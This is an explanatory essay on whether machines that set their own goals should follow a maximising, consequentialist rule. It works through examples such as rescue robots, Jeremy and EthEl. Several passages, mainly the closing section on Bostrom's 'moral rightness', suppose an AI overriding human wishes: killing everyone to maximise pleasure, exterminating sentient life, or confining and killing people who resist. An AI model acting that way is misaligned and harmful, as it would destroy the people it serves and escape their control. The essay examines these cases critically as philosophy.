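# Choosing the best act as a moral foundation for machines that set their own goals

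## The rule "do the best act" and what it means for a machine to choose its goals

Researchers in machine ethics, a field between philosophy and computer science, study how a machine ought to treat those its actions affect and how engineers could build one that does so. They call a machine that makes moral decisions an artificial moral agent, though they disagree on whether making such decisions also takes understanding, consciousness or responsibility. One proposal is to give the machine a single principle, to do the best of all the acts open to it. The principle comes from utilitarianism, the moral theory of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, and it appeals partly because computers are good at finding the largest number in a list. The proposal is harder to assess when the machine must also choose its own goals, because it needs a standard for ranking acts and might have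 to choose that standard too.

### The maximising rule

The maximising rule holds that an act is right only if no available act is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* entry gives the classic version: an act is right if and only if it produces a greater balance of good over bad than anything else the agent could have done instead. (Read literally, "greater" leaves no right act when two acts tie for first place. "No available act is better" lets the agent do either.)

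An agent seldom knows for certain what an act will lead to, so in practice it has to work with expected value. It lists the possible outcomes of the act, multiplies the value of each by its probability, and adds up the products:

EV(a) = Σ P(o | a) × V(o)

Here *a* is an act, the sum runs over every outcome *o*, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent does *a*, and V(o) is a number for how good the outcome is. V is the value function, which engineers call a utility function when an agent uses it to choose. The agent does the act with the highest EV. Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, write nearly the same formula for an imaginary hospital robot. Their version also averages over facts about the present that the robot does not know, such as whether a patient who has called for it wants a glass of water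 or needs resuscitation.

Suppose a rescue robot reaches a flooded street with time for one attempt. It can save one person for certain, try for two people in another house with a 0.9 chance of saving both, or try for five people further off with a 0.5 chance of saving all five. A failed attempt saves nobody. If every life counts as one, the expected values are 1.0, 1.8 and 2.5, and the robot should go for the five.

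That answer depends on the words "if every life counts as one", which a designer put there. Two other designers might have put something else:

| Value function | Save one (certain) | Try for two (0.9) | Try for five (0.5) | Best act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every life counts as one | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.5 | Try for five |
| Each further life adds less (value is the square root of the number saved) | 1.0 | 1.27 | 1.12 | Try for two |
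| The single person is the robot's owner and counts as three | 3.0 | 1.8 | 2.5 | Save one |

The probabilities and the rule are the same in every row. A designer who dreads the robot coming back with nobody might pick the middle row, and a company that sells robots to owners might pick the bottom one. The maximising rule does not determine which of them is right. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that their own formula works this way, since a designer who sets the reward for resuscitating a patient above the penalty for a flat battery gets a robot that puts human lives before its own operation.

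Consequentialists have variously defined V in terms of pleasure, satisfied preferences, knowledge, friendship, fairness and respect for rights. Under most of these definitions, the best act in a flood would be to save people, but in less dramatic cases the best act can differ from one definition to another. A care robot might have good reason to calm a frightened patient with a falsehood if its designer counts only pleasure and pain, but less reason if the designer also counts true belief as good in itself, as the philosopher G. E. Moore did.

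The rule must also specify whether actual or likely consequences count. The robot that goes for the five has an even chance of saving nobody, and whether it would then have acted wrongly depends on this choice. The Stanford entry gives the example of Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home. The bus crashes and the teenager dies. Some utilitarians go by actual consequences and say that Alice acted wrongly but is not to blame. Others go by what was likely or foreseeable and say that she did nothing wrong. The formula above uses likely consequences, which seems the only workable choice for a machine, since it can act only on the probabilities it has at the time.

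### Three claims that often travel together

Writers on machine ethics tend to combine the maximising rule, that only the best act is right, with the claims that outcomes alone settle whether an act is right and that everyone's good counts equally. Della Foresta (2020), in *Consequentialism and Machine Ethics*, includes all three in defining consequentialism as "teleological, maximising, and impartial", where "teleological" means that acts are judged by their consequences. Della Foresta also expects any future general AI to have these properties in some form.

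They are separate claims, though. The Stanford entry breaks classic utilitarianism into eleven parts and points out that most pairs of them are logically independent, so a philosopher can accept one and reject another. In the bottom row of the table, for example, the robot judges by outcomes and does the best act, but its owner counts for more than other people. Someone else might judge by outcomes and count everyone equally, yet think that going for the two people is good enough even when going for the five would be better. This view is called satisficing, and Portmore's *Consequentialism* lists the choice between maximising and satisficing among the many things consequentialists disagree about. On Portmore's account, all they share is that they rank outcomes and let the moral status of an act rise with the rank of its outcome.

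One can also care about everyone equally and deny that outcomes alone determine which act is right. In a well-known thought experiment, a surgeon could kill one healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. Most people think killing him would be abominable, and many would explain that he has the same right not to be killed as anyone else.

Because these claims are independent, evidence that one holds for a machine is not evidence that the others do. A route planner, for example, picks the shortest of thousands of routes without taking anyone's good into account. So even if Della Foresta is right that a future general AI would maximise something, it might not be impartial.

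The claim about outcomes may also rule out less than it seems to. Some philosophers argue that any plausible moral theory can take a consequentialist form, given a flexible enough value function. If V can depend on who is acting, the surgeon can rank a world in which he himself has killed someone below one in which five others die. A surgeon who maximises V will then leave the healthy patient alone. Someone who knows that a machine "maximises value", but doesn't know its value function, therefore knows very little about what it will do.

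### A standard of rightness or a way of deciding

The maximising rule can serve as a standard of rightness, which an act meets or fails to meet whether or not anybody checked beforehand, or as a decision procedure, which the agent works through before acting. In the simplest form of act-consequentialism, as *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* describes it, the rule is both. Most consequentialists treat it only as a standard. Bentham did not expect anyone to run his calculation of pleasures and pains before every moral judgment, and Mill thought it a misunderstanding to suppose that people should keep the good of the whole world in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the distinction to investing. Total return is what makes an investment good, but an investor may do better by buying an index fund than by trying to pick the stocks with the highest return.

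With machines, different parties can do the two jobs. In the flood, a robot that spends ten minutes estimating probabilities might fail to save people whom a simpler robot would have reached by following a fixed instruction such as "go to the nearest occupied house". An engineer who accepts maximising as the standard would then have a reason to install the fixed instruction, and the robot would never compute an expected value.

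The reverse arrangement is also possible, and Baum and colleagues come close to it. Their robot maximises expected utility in its ordinary work, but they do not accept maximising as the test of what it ought to do. They imagine the robot beside a patient who needs resuscitation. It has enough power to help him but not to get back to its charger afterwards, and further emergencies are likely later in the day. Leaving the patient and recharging can easily have the higher expected utility. Baum and colleagues think the robot should stay, partly because people who saw it leave would stop trusting it. They want explicit moral principles that rule out some options whatever the expected utility.

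A maximiser can make the obvious reply that lost trust is a bad outcome and should be counted in V. Baum and colleagues largely accept this for a full moral agent built on a consequentialist morality, since it would take the effects on trust into account. But they reply that the systems engineers actually build are not full moral agents, and that the people who have to live with these systems do not all accept consequentialism. The disagreement is therefore partly about ethics and partly about how far anyone should rely on a machine's estimates.

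### Three ways to choose a goal

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it serves another goal. If the rescue robot looks for a ladder to reach a window, finding the ladder is an instrumental goal. The utility function sets the final goal implicitly. Totschnig (2020) explains in *Fully Autonomous AI* that the function gives a relative value to every possible outcome, and the outcome with the highest value is in effect what the agent is after.

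"The machine chooses its own goals" can then mean any of three things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

The least demanding is choosing steps towards a goal that someone else has set. The robot's operator tells it to get the five people out, and it decides whether to go by the stairs or the roof. A self-driving car does the same when it changes lanes, since its purpose, to drive safely and efficiently from one place to another, was set before the trip began.

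Choosing goals by a fixed standard is more demanding. Nobody tells the robot whom to rescue, or even whether to spend the day rescuing people or clearing drains. It surveys the town and draws up its own list of projects by counting expected lives saved, a standard it did not choose. Totschnig finds an example in a model by Witkowski and Stathis, who say that an autonomous agent must be able to "set and maintain its own agenda of goals". Their model, however, gives the agent a preference ordering at the outset, and this ordering ultimately determines which goals it will choose. Totschnig concludes that the goals on the agenda are subordinate ones. This seems right, although someone watching the machine could find it hard to tell that they are subordinate.

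The most demanding way to choose a goal is to choose the standard itself, which corresponds to choosing the row in the table. The robot would have to decide whether every life counts equally, whether its owner counts for more, or whether it should care about saving lives at all. Totschnig calls this capacity full autonomy, and his example is an agent that decides by itself to pursue knowledge or justice. He argues that a general intelligence might well come to revise its final goal, which most of the literature denies.

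The matter is contentious because the robot needs a value function to pick the *best* row, and the value functions available to it are the rows themselves.

### Two meanings of "autonomy"

When engineers call a machine autonomous, they usually mean that it chooses its own steps. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) cites NASA's definition, which is the ability to function independently to achieve goals. Both definitions concern how much supervision the machine needs, and neither requires it to have any influence over its purpose.

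In philosophy the word has kept more of its Greek sense, from *auto* (by oneself) and *nomos* (law). Immanuel Kant described autonomy as the capacity to "give oneself the law", which Totschnig glosses as deciding for oneself what one's goal or principle of action will be. That is the choice of the standard. (Kant meant more than picking a goal one happens to like, since he thought a self-given law had to rest on reasons valid for everyone.)

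*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* moves from one sense of autonomy to the other. It gives the philosophical definition, including the Greek root, and in the next sentence concludes, with a "Hence", that autonomy in AI involves the absence of direct, real-time human intervention. This does not follow, because a machine could work unsupervised for a year on a purpose it had no part in choosing. It could also, at least in principle, choose its own purpose and still ask permission before every step.

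The phrase "full autonomy" has two uses. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces a scale on which full autonomy is the top level, where a system can perform all tasks without oversight or control. The compendium adds that no such agents are yet in operation. A system could reach that level and still have none of what Totschnig calls full autonomy. From here on, the phrase has Totschnig's meaning.

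*Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) comes closer to the philosophical sense by distinguishing weak from strong autonomy. A weakly autonomous system chooses its actions under goals that others have defined, which is how the paper describes many current systems. A strongly autonomous system sets "its own goals and values". This distinction has no obvious place for an agent like the one in Witkowski and Stathis's model, which sets its own goals but not its own values. Such agents matter in practice because a machine that sets its own goals by a fixed standard can look fully self-directed.

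### Behaving ethically and reasoning about ethics

Whether a machine reasons about ethics is a separate question from how it gets its goals, and most writers on machine ethics approach it with a classification by the philosopher James Moor. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor starts with ethical impact agents, whose actions have good or bad effects whether or not anyone intended them. Even a digital watch is one if it gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, like a cash machine that pays out the right amount. Explicit ethical agents can identify ethically relevant information, apply general principles to new situations and resolve conflicts between principles reasonably. Full ethical agents do all this and also have consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do.

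For Moor, the important distinction is between implicit and explicit agents. An implicit agent's actions conform to ethics, while an explicit agent uses ethical principles to decide how to act. The flood robot with the fixed instruction to go to the nearest occupied house is an implicit agent. A robot that weighs lives and probabilities, and can apply the same principle to a fire or a landslide, is at least partway to being an explicit one. Both might go to the same house, in which case an observer could not tell from their behavior which was which. Moor suggests asking the machine to justify its decisions and comparing its justifications with those of good human decision-makers.

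An explicit ethical agent need not have chosen the principles it reasons from. Moor counts the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories as explicit ethical agents. They consult three laws before they act, but their makers imprinted those laws on their brains. A maximising robot with a value function installed at the factory would not have chosen its principles either. Full autonomy does not guarantee any ethics. A machine that made the pursuit of knowledge its only law would be fully autonomous in Totschnig's sense, but it might treat the people around it as an obstacle or a source of data. Totschnig himself asks how confident anyone could be that a fully autonomous machine would choose a law that included respect for human beings.

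## The case for building machine morality on maximising

### A theory that never falls silent

A care robot might have two rules of equal weight, to keep patients safe and to respect their wishes. These rules conflict when a patient refuses a drug she badly needs. A person would hesitate and then act, but a program might stop with an error or carry on as though there were no conflict. Stopping is tolerable when a nurse is nearby, but a general AI would often work unsupervised. Della Foresta bases much of the case for maximising on this problem, arguing that designers should not give a machine a theory that can fail to produce an answer, and that consequentialism always produces one because it has no second standard to conflict with the first.

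A machine can also compute the answer in two steps. It first rates the possible outcomes without using the idea of right action, then uses those ratings to determine which act is right. A theory that defined a good outcome as one in which everybody acts rightly would make this calculation circular. The answers should also be consistent enough for people to predict them. For consistency, Della Foresta rejects a mixed theory on which a machine would maximise in emergencies and follow fixed duties otherwise. Della Foresta is also wary of letting machines acquire their morality through simulated evolution or from examples, because nobody can yet rely on what they would learn.

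Della Foresta's example has two self-driving cars on a crowded motorway. Car A, in the right lane, carries five people and car B, in the left lane, carries one. The cars can communicate. A third car, with a human driver, careens towards A, too fast for any human to react. Car A can brake or accelerate, which may set off a chain of crashes, or it can do nothing and be hit. Alternatively, B can drive off the road so that A can swerve into the empty lane. Della Foresta counts more than five people harmed if A brakes, accelerates or does nothing, and at least one if B leaves the road. B therefore leaves the road, which harms its passenger.

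These figures count the people harmed and ignore how likely each of them is to die, which Della Foresta concedes is a simplification. Suppose each of A's five passengers has a 10 per cent chance of dying in the collision. Leaving the other cars aside, the expected number of deaths is 0.5. If B's passenger has an 80 per cent chance of dying when B leaves the road, the expected number of deaths from the sacrifice is 0.8, and B should stay where it is. The rule gives a definite answer both times, but the answer's reliability depends on a crash estimate that the cars made in a fraction of a second.

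A ranked list of rules can guarantee an answer, as maximising does. Asimov's three laws are ranked, so a robot that cannot satisfy them all obeys the highest. But a ranking ignores how much is at stake. The law against harming humans outranks the law to obey orders even when the harm is a bruised thumb and the order is to save a city's only archive from a fire. A maximiser compares the sizes of the two stakes, which seems a better reason to prefer it than the absence of conflict between rules.

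Engineers who set out to build an ordered list of rules sometimes end up building a maximiser. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) describes a small humanoid robot that Vanderelst and Winfield programmed with Asimov's laws. They gave a breach of the first law the largest negative utility and a breach of the third law the smallest. Every few seconds the robot simulated the results of its current plan, and if the simulation showed a breach, the robot dropped the plan and acted to minimise negative utility. Nallur thinks this makes the robot's ethics extremely fragile, because one mistyped character in the utility function could reverse its priorities.

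### Jeremy's arithmetic

The simplest working version of the proposal is Jeremy, a 2004 program named after Bentham. According to *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006), it follows hedonistic act utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone affected equally.

Jeremy advises a human user and takes no action itself. The user describes an act and names a person it would affect. The user picks one of five levels of pleasure for that person, from "very pleasurable" to "very displeasurable", and one of three levels of likelihood. Jeremy converts the level of pleasure into a number from 2 to −2 and the likelihood into 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, and multiplies them. For each act, it adds up the products for everyone affected, and it recommends the act with the highest total.

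Suppose a care home must choose between an evening and an afternoon concert. Ada loves music and prefers it in the evening. Ben sleeps next door to the hall. Cora doesn't much care.

| Person | Evening concert | Afternoon concert |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 |
| Ben | −2 × 0.5 = −1.0 | −1 × 0.2 = −0.2 |
| Cora | −1 × 0.2 = −0.2 | 0 × 0.8 = 0 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Jeremy recommends the afternoon. The full algorithm also includes duration, so each person's score is intensity × duration × probability. If Ada's enjoyment of the evening concert would last three days, and every other effect would last one day, her evening score rises from 1.6 to 4.8. The evening total becomes 3.6, and Jeremy recommends the evening instead.

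Anderson and colleagues think an ideal version of Jeremy could follow the theory better than people do. It would do the sums strictly where people estimate, it would not favour itself or its friends, and it would consider every possible act. (Jeremy itself scores only the acts that its user thinks of.)

Anderson and colleagues nevertheless moved on to a different theory. They want an ethical theory for machines to be consistent, give an answer in every dilemma, be practical to follow, and agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists. Hedonistic act utilitarianism can meet the first three requirements, but most ethicists believe it fails the last, since it can permit killing one person to save five. One of their later programs, MedEthEx, advised health workers on whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment. It used three duties: to avoid harm, to do good and to respect the patient's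 autonomy. They trained it on ethicists' verdicts in four of the 18 possible cases, and it arrived at a principle that covered the rest.

*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, which defends a utilitarian machine against this change of theory, replies that a machine that follows duties needs numbers too. Its example is EthEl, a robot that the Andersons designed to remind an elderly patient to take her medicine. EthEl scores each act on avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. Early in the day, a reminder scores 0, 0 and −1, because it would annoy the patient and do her no good yet. Holding back scores 0, 0 and 2. The paper adds up the scores to get −1 and 2, so EthEl holds back. Some hours later, a reminder scores 2, 2 and −1, and EthEl reminds her.

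If EthEl worked that way, it would be a maximiser with three kinds of value instead of one. But Anderson and colleagues had their system learn logical rules from cases, partly because, they say, fixed weights cannot express how the duties relate to one another. The rules compare two acts duty by duty and set a minimum difference for each duty. A machine can therefore put numbers on moral considerations without maximising their sum.

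### Counting preferences instead of pleasures

Jeremy relies on its user to judge how much pleasure an act will bring. A guest essay on the website Reducing Suffering argues that nobody can define pleasure or pain for an arbitrary kind of agent without referring to what that agent prefers. It proposes that machines maximise preference satisfaction instead. The machine would estimate what each creature is trying to achieve and how strongly, then choose the act that satisfies the most preference overall. A human's preferences would count for more than a mouse's, and a mouse's for more than a bacterium's.

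Critics often object that a machine rigidly applying a moral principle would do something nobody wants, such as installing a dictatorship or drugging everyone into bliss. The main attraction of maximising preferences is that it answers this objection. According to the essay, a machine that maximises preferences would avoid such an outcome because nobody wants it. If people object strongly enough to being governed by cost-benefit sums, the machine will behave as though it followed fixed rules.

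This theory can be applied to the surgeon who could use one healthy man's organs to save five patients. If each person's preference to stay alive has a strength of 100, the operation satisfies 500 units of preference and frustrates 100, for a gain of 400. If the townspeople also each have a mild preference, of strength 0.1, not to live in a place where this happens, a town of 10,000 subtracts 1,000 from that gain, and the machine leaves the man alone. A village of 1,000 subtracts only 100, and the machine operates. Keeping the operation secret would make no difference, because a preference can be frustrated without its owner finding out. In this respect the theory does better than one that counts only pleasure, but it still makes the man's safety depend on how many neighbours he has.

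The essay also claims that giving machines non-consequentialist rules would be dangerous. A rule such as "do not kill" depends on distinctions between killing and letting die, direct and indirect consequences, and intended and merely foreseen outcomes. People draw these lines by intuition. Nobody thinks it wrong in itself to lift an arm and pull back a forefinger, but it is wrong if the hand holds a gun aimed at someone. So even the rule against killing refers to consequences, and a programmer would have to specify which ones count. A machine that did not think in causal chains as people do might draw the line somewhere no human would. The essay also argues that the people a machine affects care about what happens to them, and it compares a powerful AI to a thunderstorm, whose intentions nobody asks about as long as it does no harm.

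These arguments support a weaker conclusion than the essay's. A maximiser has to predict the results of each act, so a strange understanding of causes would make it choose badly too. And if only results matter, an engineer should install whichever design gives the best results, which may be a flat prohibition. Nallur notes that a constraint, a statement of what must never happen, can give mathematical certainty that a machine will never reach a particular state. A designer who is unsure of the value function has good reason to want that certainty.

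### Maximisers that look after themselves

Della Foresta's two cars cooperate because both count everyone equally. A manufacturer might well find it easier to sell a car that always protects its own passengers. If B were such a car, it would stay in its lane, and A's five passengers would be hurt. Della Foresta concludes that the best outcome requires every machine to share the same impartial standard, which would be hard to achieve among competing companies.

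The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that agents who care only about their own utility still have reason to accept moral limits. His argument starts from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by exploiting the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither exploits the other than if both do.

Suppose two delivery robots from rival firms share a snowed-up road, and each can either help clear it or leave the work to the other. If both help, each makes three deliveries that day. If neither helps, each makes one. If only one helps, it makes none and the other makes five. A robot that maximises its own deliveries will shirk, because shirking brings five deliveries instead of three if the other helps, and one instead of none if the other shirks. The other robot shirks for the same reason, so they make one delivery each.

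Gauthier's solution is to choose a disposition instead of a single act. A straightforward maximiser always takes the act that is best for itself. A constrained maximiser cooperates with partners it expects to cooperate, even though it could gain by cheating them, and otherwise looks after itself. The disposition pays if agents can tell each other apart reasonably well. Let *p* be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate, and let *q* be the chance that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for a cooperator and gets exploited. If half the robots are of each kind, the expected deliveries per meeting are

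Constrained: 1 + ½ × *p* × (3 − 1) − ½ × *q* × (1 − 0) = 1 + *p* − 0.5*q*

Straightforward: 1 + ½ × *q* × (5 − 1) = 1 + 2*q*

Constraint is the better policy whenever *p* is more than two and a half times *q*. With *p* at 0.9 and *q* at 0.2, the constrained robots average 1.8 deliveries and the straightforward ones 1.4. If the robots read each other badly, with *p* at 0.6 and *q* at 0.3, the constrained robots do worse, averaging 1.45 deliveries to the straightforward ones' 1.6.

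Programs can publish their dispositions, whereas people can only guess at each other's. Peter Danielson used this in *Artificial Morality* (1992), where he wrote simple computer players that could inspect one another's principles. Some players always cooperated, and others always defected (refused to cooperate). A conditional cooperator cooperated with any player that would cooperate with it. Danielson added a reciprocal cooperator, which cooperated only when this was necessary to get cooperation in return, so it exploited players that cooperated unconditionally. With the delivery payoffs, each player scores as follows against each possible partner.

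| Player | Against unconditional cooperator | Against unconditional defector | Against conditional cooperator | Against reciprocal cooperator | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Unconditional defector | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Conditional cooperator | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

Danielson concluded that reciprocal cooperation was the more successful disposition. Both kinds of cautious cooperator beat the defector, which supports the view that self-interested machines can keep agreements. The result is weaker as an account of morality, because the winner takes advantage of the most generous player in the game. Gauthier's theory has a related gap, since it gives an agent reason to restrain itself only towards those who can offer something in return. This leaves out animals and many of the sick,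 possibly including a care robot's patients.

An impartial maximiser instead adds up both robots' deliveries, and helping always gives the larger total: six instead of five if the other robot helps, and five instead of two if it shirks. The maximiser therefore always helps, which puts it in the top row of the table, and its own standard gives it no reason to object to being exploited. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2025), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi fine-tuned a language model on repeated prisoner's dilemmas, using the sum of the two players' payoffs as one of their moral rewards. They found that moral rewards could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy it had picked up earlier, and that some of what it learned carried over to other simple games.

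### Sacrificing one person for others

Nobody asks the passenger in car B, and critics of utilitarianism think this kind of omission shows what is wrong with the theory. An individual can sensibly accept a painful operation now for better health later, because the same person suffers the pain and gets the benefit. John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism extends this reasoning to society, as though all its members were one person. The five passengers' gain does not compensate the one who dies. Philosophers call this the separateness of persons.

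If a machine simply adds up pleasures and injuries, enough small pleasures will outweigh any injury. Suppose a prank would very likely hurt one man badly and mildly amuse three onlookers. On Jeremy's scale, the man scores −2 × 0.8, or −1.6, and the onlookers together score 3 × 1 × 0.8, or 2.4, so Jeremy recommends the prank. A designer could extend the scale to −1,000, but a few thousand onlookers would still outweigh the injury.

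Grau's *There is no ‘I’ in ‘Robot’* (2010, first published in 2006) approaches the question through the film *I, Robot*. In the film, a robot reaches two people trapped in sinking cars. It calculates that a detective has a 45 per cent chance of survival and a young girl 11 per cent, and it saves the detective, who never forgives the decision. Later, a central computer decides to protect humanity from itself by confining people and killing those who resist. Both machines maximise, but the objection from separateness applies mainly to the computer. The robot could not save both people, and it did not use either as a means to save the other. The detective thinks a child should come first, which is a disagreement about the value function.

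Grau also considers whether robots might need one ethic for dealing with people and another for dealing with each other. If a robot is not a person, dismantling one to repair five others wrongs nobody, so the objection to maximising does not apply among robots. But this defends maximising only where it matters least, and not in cases such as a hospital robot's treatment of patients.

Defenders of maximising reply that the five are also separate persons, each with only one life to lose. A critic who would let them die to respect the distinctness of the one owes the five an explanation. This is probably the maximisers' strongest point, and it may be why many people who would not kill the healthy patient would still steer a runaway vehicle towards one person instead of five.

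*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* relies instead on the philosopher R. M. Hare's two-level theory. On this theory, people in everyday life are short of time and information, so they should keep to ordinary moral rules, which have evolved to promote good results. Only an impartial thinker with full information and enough time should reason directly as a utilitarian and break a rule when doing so would produce better results. People almost never meet these conditions, so in practice they should leave the healthy patient alone. This reply gets weaker as machines get better, however. The paper recommends that a machine begin with ordinary duties and perhaps move on to utilitarian reasoning as its information grows. The machine could then conclude that it should sacrifice the healthy patient, which is what worried the critics.

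### How much the rule demands

If only the best act is right, someone who spends an evening at the cinema has probably acted wrongly, because the time or the money could have done more good elsewhere. The essay on Reducing Suffering discusses whether failing to donate $3,000 that would save a life is wrong in the same sense as killing. A strict maximiser has trouble denying that it is. Many people object that this is too much to ask, which philosophers call the demandingness objection.

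Always having to choose the best act is unbearable for a person because it leaves too little room for a life of their own. The same rule might suit a robot well, since a machine without an "I", as the title of Grau's essay suggests, has no life of its own to give up.

The demands still fall on the robot's owner, though. A household robot that always chose the best act would leave the dishes and go to help at the nearest hospital. A financial assistant with access to its owner's savings would start giving them away, $3,000 at a time. The owner wouldn't have agreed to these sacrifices, and few people would buy such a machine.

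Satisficing is the usual alternative to maximising. *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek, 2024) describes an agent that has a threshold for each of its values and scores each possible fact on every value. A fact is acceptable only if it reaches every threshold. If the thresholds are 1 for privacy and 2 for law enforcement, a fact that scores 2 on privacy and 1 on law enforcement fails, and one that scores 1 and 3 passes. The agent acts to bring about acceptable facts and remove unacceptable ones. A high score on one value cannot make up for a score below the threshold on another, so the agent never trades all its privacy for a little more law enforcement.

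This relaxes the demand but loses the feature that Della Foresta valued, because several acts may be good enough and Wyner and colleagues leave the choice between them for later work. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* has the opposite problem. It counts a choice as good enough if it makes some people happier and nobody unhappier. On Della Foresta's motorway every option hurts somebody, so none would qualify.

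### What the machine has to know

A consequentialist robot needs a way to describe its situation, list its possible acts, predict what each would lead to and judge how good the result would be, as Gips, in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, sets out. Critics object that the consequences of an act spread indefinitely, so that the robot would have to be nearly omniscient. (The cost of the computation is a further problem.)

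Della Foresta replies that the robot only has to do as well as a human being, and humans act on consequences while knowing far less than a machine could. The robot can also use shortcuts, such as focusing on its immediate surroundings and heavily discounting the distant future. The first point is convincing, but the shortcuts are riskier, because a machine that ignores distant people for convenience treats them the same way as a machine that gives their interests less weight. If it has good reason to expect large effects far away, ignoring them conflicts with the impartiality Della Foresta wants.

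In *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, Bench-Capon (2019) also thinks the objection misreads the theory, since an agent can rely on good reasons to expect that an act will raise or lower utility. But Bench-Capon's own example, taken from Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper, shows that such an agent needs much more than facts. In summer each agent can either play or do unpleasant work that stores up food. In winter an agent that played will starve unless a worker gives it food that the worker could have feasted on.

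An agent that looks one step ahead will play. If it looks as far ahead as winter, it sees that playing may kill it, depending on what the others do, and that if everybody plays, everybody dies. It still has to know whether a short, merry life is worse than a long, dull one, and counting pleasure may not answer that. Bench-Capon has to use the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, in which food comes before self-fulfilment, to conclude that the agent should work.

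The worker's choice in winter is harder. Preventing hunger ranks above feasting, which suggests that the worker should share. Bench-Capon points out that sharing would also endorse the other agent's idleness, and that a society may do better if its members keep to a rule against doing so. Two consequentialist machines with the same information could therefore disagree about whether to let someone starve, if one assessed single acts and the other general rules.

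### How often engineers have chosen it

Machine ethics has included consequentialist work since its early days. The programme for a 2005 symposium, published by AAAI (2005), an association of AI researchers, lists papers on Jeremy and the Utilibot, a mobile robot based on utilitarianism. But consequentialism has not become the standard approach. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) reviewed 49 papers that either built an ethical machine or described one in enough detail for someone else to build it. Of the 50 entries in their classification, nine are purely consequentialist and 15 are purely deontological, meaning that they work from rules or duties. Another 11 combine consequentialism with something else, and rules take priority in six of these.

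Nearly all the consequentialist machines apply the principle to each act separately, as Jeremy does. According to Tolmeijer and colleagues, the practical difficulties are working out which consequences to include, putting numbers on them, and deciding whether it is appropriate to add those numbers. Nallur's survey from the same year found no consensus on which theory suits which kind of machine.

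These counts are weak evidence of how well the machines work. Many of the papers sketch an idea more than they build a system, and few provide code. The newest entries in the classification date from 2018, so it leaves out the language models that now dominate AI.

The survey also covers only systems whose designers focused mainly on ethical behaviour. Maximising is used far more widely, since in reinforcement learning a program learns to choose whatever brings the highest expected reward. Abel and colleagues suggested in 2016 that a machine could learn ethical responses this way, and Nallur sees an advantage in the designer not having to commit to a definite moral theory. The designer must still write a utility function that rewards the right things, and the machine can learn only from what it can observe.

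## Maximising when the machine does not know which moral theory is true

A designer who cannot settle on a value function could tell the machine to do whatever is morally best and leave it to discover what that is. For a machine that sets its own goals, this is probably the most attractive version of the maximising rule. The rescue robot would work out for itself whether every life counts equally or its owner counts for more, so it would pick the row of the table. The designer would supply only the instruction to look for the correct row. (A machine that chose even that instruction would need some further standard for choosing it.)

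### Doing what is right, or only what is permissible

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this proposal "moral rightness". It builds on his earlier claim, in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence* (2006), that to the extent that ethics is an intellectual pursuit, a superintelligence (a machine far more intelligent than any human) could easily surpass people in moral thinking. The machine would first learn human language well enough to understand "morally right" as an ordinary adult does. It would then look for acts that fit the description, while also working on the philosophical question of what the description means.

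Bostrom compares this approach with AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, in which a machine would do what humanity would want if people knew more, had thought longer and had grown closer together. Its designers would have to decide whose wishes to include, such as those of future generations or people with severe dementia, and how much agreement to require. A machine that looks for the moral truth needs neither decision, and it would still act rightly if humanity's considered wishes turned out to be vile.

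KatjaGrace (2015), in *Superintelligence 24*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, doubts that designers need to choose moral rightness in advance, because if people care about objective morality, a machine that carries out their considered wishes will investigate it anyway. This is a fair point, but it doesn't help in the case that worries Bostrom, where people on reflection don't care enough about morality.

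The moral truth might also be very bad for human beings. If the machine discovers that hedonistic utilitarianism, the theory behind Jeremy, is correct, it might convert all the matter it can reach into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently. Human brains are unlikely to be the most efficient device, so everyone would die. In *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, the mathematician Haggstrom (2014) describes a bleaker possibility, in which every sentient being suffers more than it enjoys and evolution has deluded people about this. The best attainable total of pleasure minus suffering would then be zero, and the machine would try to reach it by exterminating all sentient life.

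Bostrom's weaker variant, "moral permissibility", tells the machine to find the morally permissible acts and take one that humanity's extrapolated volition would prefer. How much this helps depends on whether the true theory is a maximising one. Suppose a machine that runs a city has three plans, which score 100, 99 and 60 by the true theory, and the residents would much prefer the second. The machine can choose that plan if the theory permits any plan above 90, but it must choose the first if the theory permits only the best act. In that case, the residents' wishes matter only when plans tie for best. Bostrom recognises this difficulty, which means that the weaker variant gives almost no protection against a maximising theory.

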